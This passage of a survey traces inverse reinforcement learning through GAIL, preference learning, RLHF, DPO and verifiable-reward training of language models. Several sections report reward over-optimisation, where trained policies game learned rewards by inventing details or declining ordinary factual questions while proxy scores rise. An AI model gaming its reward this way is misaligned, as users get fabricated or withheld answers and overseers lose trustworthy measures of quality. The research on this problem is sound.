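Suppose the gardener spends 60 per cent of days in the orchard, 30 per cent in the greenhouse and 10 per cent indoors, where the reward is 0. With both weights at 0, the model predicts a third of days in each place. The gradient is 0.27 for the orchard and −0.03 for the greenhouse, so the first step raises the orchard weight and slightly lowers the greenhouse weight. The weights end up at ln 6, or 1.79, for the orchard and ln 3, or 1.10, for the greenhouse, which gives proportions of 6 to 3 to 1. The policy chooses afresh each morning, as she does, unlike the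 mixture that the 2004 method returned. But an ordinary planner with these weights would choose the orchard every day, because they reproduce her behaviour only together with the noisy choice rule that the learner assumed when fitting them.

Maximum entropy IRL keeps a separate reward and plans inside the learning loop. Every update requires a prediction of how often each state will be visited. To compute it, the algorithm works backwards from the possible end states, much as value iteration does, and then forwards to count the expected visits.

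Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded from the cars of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The model used the same weights for every trip, whatever the destination. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, it predicted routes for 7,403 others. On average, its predictions shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route.

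In the same comparison, the Boltzmann model of choices at each junction scored 77.3 per cent. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the junction model gives the third route half the probability and the other two a quarter each, because it splits the probability at the first turning. The path model gives each route a third.

The separate reward is useful here because a planner can use it to find a route to a destination that appears in none of the recordings. The weights can also be interpreted in terms of time, with each additional road segment carrying a penalty equal to 1.4 seconds of driving. However, the test measured how well the model predicted drivers' routes on a road network it already knew, and it does not show that the weights reflect what the drivers cared about.

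### A classifier in place of a reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why IRL should learn a reward function if the goal is imitation. The function "explains expert behavior but does not directly tell the learner how to act", and many IRL algorithms solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round to find it. Researchers then often judge the result by how well the final policy imitates the expert.

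"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" first derives the policy that results from running maximum entropy IRL and then planning with the recovered reward. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These discounted counts are like feature expectations with one feature for every state-action pair. If the reward function is unrestricted, IRL followed by planning gives a policy whose counts match the expert's exactly. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of this matching problem, and they push the policy towards actions it takes less often than the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is a restricted version in which the rewards must be weighted sums of the designer's features.

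Exact matching isn't practical with a few recordings, since the learner would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do while someone was watching. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, known as GAIL, instead trains a classifier D alongside the policy π:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train D to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, with values near 1 for the policy's and near 0 for the expert's.
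3. Change the policy slightly to lower its expected total of log D, and repeat.

Suppose the learner spends 80 per cent of days in the orchard and 20 per cent in the greenhouse, while the gardener spends 60 per cent in the orchard and 40 per cent in the greenhouse. The best classifier gives each place the learner's share divided by the sum of both shares, which is 0.57 for the orchard and 0.33 for the greenhouse. The learner lowers its total by spending more time in the greenhouse. Once it reaches the gardener's 60 to 40 split, the best classifier gives 0.5 for both places.

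In GAIL, planning and learning proceed together in small steps. Once the policy matches the gardener's behavior, the classifier contains no information about what the gardener wants. It was useful as a provisional reward only while the policy was still wrong, so GAIL returns a policy but no reward that could be used for planning elsewhere. Christiano reads the 2004 method in a similar way, treating its learned reward as a classifier.

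Ho and Ermon trained experts with a known reward on nine simulated control tasks and recorded a few of their trajectories. GAIL matched the expert's performance on a simulated humanoid at every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent of it. A neural network policy trained with Abbeel and Ng's features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. Cloning did better than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

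### Judgements instead of demonstrations

All of these methods need an expert who can do the task. Few people could demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, but most can recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network r̂, now usually known as a reward model, to predict the answers with this formula:

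P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which has the same form as Ziebart's path distribution when there are only two paths. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is large.

Three processes run at once. The policy acts and learns from the predicted rewards, people compare clips of what it has just done, and the reward model learns from all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as those trained with the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

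Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips did not include, and the old comparisons give no information about them. They concluded that people's feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". In Ng and Russell's third algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's loop, too, planning with a provisional reward produced the behaviour that exposed the reward's mistakes.

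Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this into a research programme. They divide the problem of getting a machine to do what its user intends into two parts. The "What?" is learning a reward function from the user's feedback, and the "How?" is training a policy to optimise it. Both happen at the same time. They expect that keeping the reward separate will let developers tell whether a failure comes from the reward or the policy, and replace the policy with a more capable one without collecting feedback again. They also expect that the machine may learn to do things the user can't, since the user only has to judge outcomes. This rests on their explicit assumption that for many tasks judging is easier than doing.

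The documented connection between early IRL and reward models is loose. Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper as an option for tasks that people can demonstrate, then explain why they need something else. They say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues on learning from people's preferences between whole trajectories, and that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. Leike and colleagues cite Russell's 1998 abstract and the papers of 2000 and 2004 as examples of learning from demonstrations, one of several kinds of feedback. They credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of their problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the approach to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

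Preference-based methods resemble early IRL in that they learn a reward function and then plan with it, and they also need a model of how people make mistakes. They differ in the evidence they use. IRL learns from demonstrations, which show what someone did when choosing among everything open to them, while preference-based methods learn from comparisons, which show what someone thinks of two things that somebody else chose. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats some preference methods as an alternative to classical IRL.

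### A penalty for moving too far

Developers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. First, the model learns to imitate good answers, which is behavioural cloning. Then people compare pairs of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of these comparisons, an approach that had failed in Pong. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The last two phases recover a reward and then plan with it, so this procedure fits the usual description of early IRL better than the 2004 algorithm did.

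A penalty limits the damage. The policy π, which gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt x, maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model as it was after the first phase. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from it: for answers drawn from π, it is the average of log(π / π_ref). The number β sets how much each unit of movement costs. The best policy is

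π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

If two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, people prefer the one with the higher reward 75 per cent of the time, according to the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 1, the trained model also gives that answer 75 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of that answer are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

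That is fine if the reward is right. Suppose instead that a flawed answer starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent and an ordinary good one starts with 99.9 per cent. The reward model has seen few answers like the flawed one and rates it ln 3 too high, which puts it above the good one.

| β | Better answer against worse, equally likely at first | Share of the flawed answer, 0.1% at first |
|---|---|---|
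| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 243 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 98% |

The mistake hardly matters under a heavy penalty, but under a light one the model gives the flawed answer almost every time, and its average score from the reward model rises as its answers get worse. This is over-optimisation, where beyond some point a policy gains learned reward without gaining in quality. The same problem occurred in the hundred rooms, where a planner ended up wherever the learner had overestimated most, but here β controls how hard the planner searches. The useful range of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value from one system can't be carried over to another.

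### How large the effect is

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a stand-in for true quality. They usually use a larger reward model, called the gold reward, and train a smaller one, the proxy, on preferences the larger model generates.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did this with policies and proxies of one to two billion parameters. They report the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward does not confirm:

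1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

By the end of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41 and 66 per cent, depending on the pair of models. It grew during training, in one run from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600, by which time the gold reward had stopped rising. The gold reward did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty. It ended at most 0.007 standard deviations below its peak with β at 0.01 or 0.05, and 0.067 below with β at 0.001.

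The harm depended on which proxy the policy had trained with. Neither proxy checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained with it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of questions about laws, towns and studies that do not exist. The range before this training was already 83 to 95 per cent, so the proxy made an existing fault worse. The other proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained with it invented details much less often, in 17 to 30 per cent of cases, but they also left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. An average score would hide both faults. The gold reward is also a learned model, although separate judge models agreed with it on about 85 per cent of pairs.

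Feedback during training helped. In some runs, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold reward for a random sample of answers, and penalised any answer whose proxy score exceeded the gold reward by more than a set amount. Checking 20 per cent of answers with a small penalty worked better than checking 2 per cent with a penalty ten times as large. The more frequent checks raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points.

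More comparisons reduce the problem slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and even a perfect optimiser can do no better than choose the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. That is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third. A developer should therefore allow K to grow only with the logarithm of M. Beyond that, the policy moves further from the reference without any information about which direction is better.

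Aouad and colleagues tested the law over that range of data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The formula √log M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain achieved. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the settings with noisy preferences. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The tests involved reweighting or selecting from existing answers, not training policies, so they don't cover whatever else can go wrong in reinforcement learning.

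Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had introduced this kind of experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They found that as a policy moves away from the reference, the gold reward at first rises like √K, then peaks and falls. The curve that they fitted for reinforcement learning is

gold reward = d(a − b log d), with d = √K

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its data. Its peak is at log d = a/b − 1, which a developer can't calculate without a source of gold rewards.

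### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Any policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and one can read that reward off from how the policy differs from the reference. The term with Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore fits the policy itself to the comparisons, by minimising

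−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

averaged over the data. Here y_w is the answer that people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the earlier example people prefer one answer 75 per cent of the time, so the difference inside σ must be ln 3. If the reference gives both answers equal probability, β log(π_w / π_l) = ln 3. The policy's odds in favour of the preferred answer are then 3 to 1 with β at 1, and about 59,000 to 1 with β at 0.1, as in the two-step method. DPO reaches the same policy without a reward model, reinforcement learning or generating new answers during training.

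Reward ambiguity does no harm in DPO when the candidate rewards differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because such rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that under mild conditions every family of such rewards includes one of the form β log(π / π_ref), so DPO can search only among rewards of that form without excluding any family. This result covers the case where the two-step method would also have found the right family, but not the case where there are too few comparisons to determine how good an unseen answer is.

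DPO merges the two steps. The reward still exists, but only as a ratio between the probabilities that two language models give an answer, so a developer can calculate it for any answer but has no separate reward model to inspect or correct. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF and matched or beat it at summarising and at single-turn dialogue.

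Removing the reward model did not stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers, also follows the 2022 curve for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not help. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in direct methods, and when a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Since DPO has no planner that searches for high scores, the fault must come from what it shares with RLHF, namely limited evidence about preferences and a formula that magnifies small differences when β is low.

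Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they compared successive versions of three published series of open language models, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The use of headings, lists and similar formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, during the DPO stage. One of the researchers' proxies had overrated the same kind of formatting.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 a separate learned reward model was one option among several. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the Tülu 3 recipe as imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program that checks each answer replaces the reward model. The program might compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the same sequence of imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

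Other developers use no preferences at this stage. Every prompt in the reinforcement learning data for Mellum 2, a language model released in May 2026, has a correctness check that a program can run. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers therefore never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". *PaperGym* (2026) calls this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the dominant way to train reasoning after a model's initial training on text.

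In RLVR, a programmer writes a test that supplies the reward, so no reward has to be inferred and training consists of the planning step alone. This brings back the hand-written reward function that IRL was supposed to replace, in areas where one is easy to write. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run and is harder to exploit than a learned model. It recommends learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way.

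Rubrics fall between hand-written and learned rewards. Someone writes a list of criteria for an answer, such as naming the main side effects of a drug, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. *PaperGym* warns that policies can exploit the judge's blind spots, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training still works when the judge makes mistakes.

Some developers have replaced part of reinforcement learning with imitation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models for separate domains, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with rewards suited to each domain. On-policy distillation then replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. A student model writes its own text and learns from the probabilities that teacher models assign to each next word. This resembles the earlier remedy for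 drift in behavioral cloning, with teacher models in place of the human expert. Lin, Zhao and colleagues point out in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) that this method ignores whether the final answer is right and, like other imitation, holds the student to the teacher's level. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does check the answer, but provides only one reward for the whole of it. Their combination of the two did better than distillation alone on six reasoning tests.

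These recipes come from developers who publish them. The companies with the most capable closed models do not give comparable detail, so there is no reliable figure for each method's share of training in frontier models.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Some researchers have gone back to demonstrations and applied IRL directly to language models. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) traces its method from Ng and Russell through GAIL. A judge learns to tell reference answers from the model's own, and the only reward is the judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to be a reference. As in GAIL, the judge and the model train together. The model learns to reason without seeing any worked reasoning during this training.

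One reason to do this instead of just imitating the answers is the old problem of drift. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result that the loss from behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps, so a text ten times as long can have a hundred times the loss. A learner with a reward practises on its own text and can learn to recover from positions that the demonstrations never reached. This is a reason to use a reward during training, but it doesn't show that the reward is worth keeping afterwards.

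*rePIRL* (2026) gives a reason to keep the reward step. It recovers a reward for each step of an expert model's reasoning. The paper acknowledges that one can often learn a nearly optimal policy from the same data without a reward, but a reward can be added to other rewards. If the expert reasons correctly but at needless length, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the recovered reward and train again. A developer with only a copy of the expert would have to find shorter examples.

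Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, come closest to the early methods. Their reward depends on a few features of the whole answer, and they learn it with a simple classifier that separates people's answers from the model's. Because the features are few and explicit, a developer can see what the reward favours. The reward improved answers when they used it only to choose the best of several, without training the policy further. Training the policy with it also improved answers, even when the model had already learned to imitate the same kind of answers. In another experiment, a single policy learned to adapt its answers to the preferences of different audiences.
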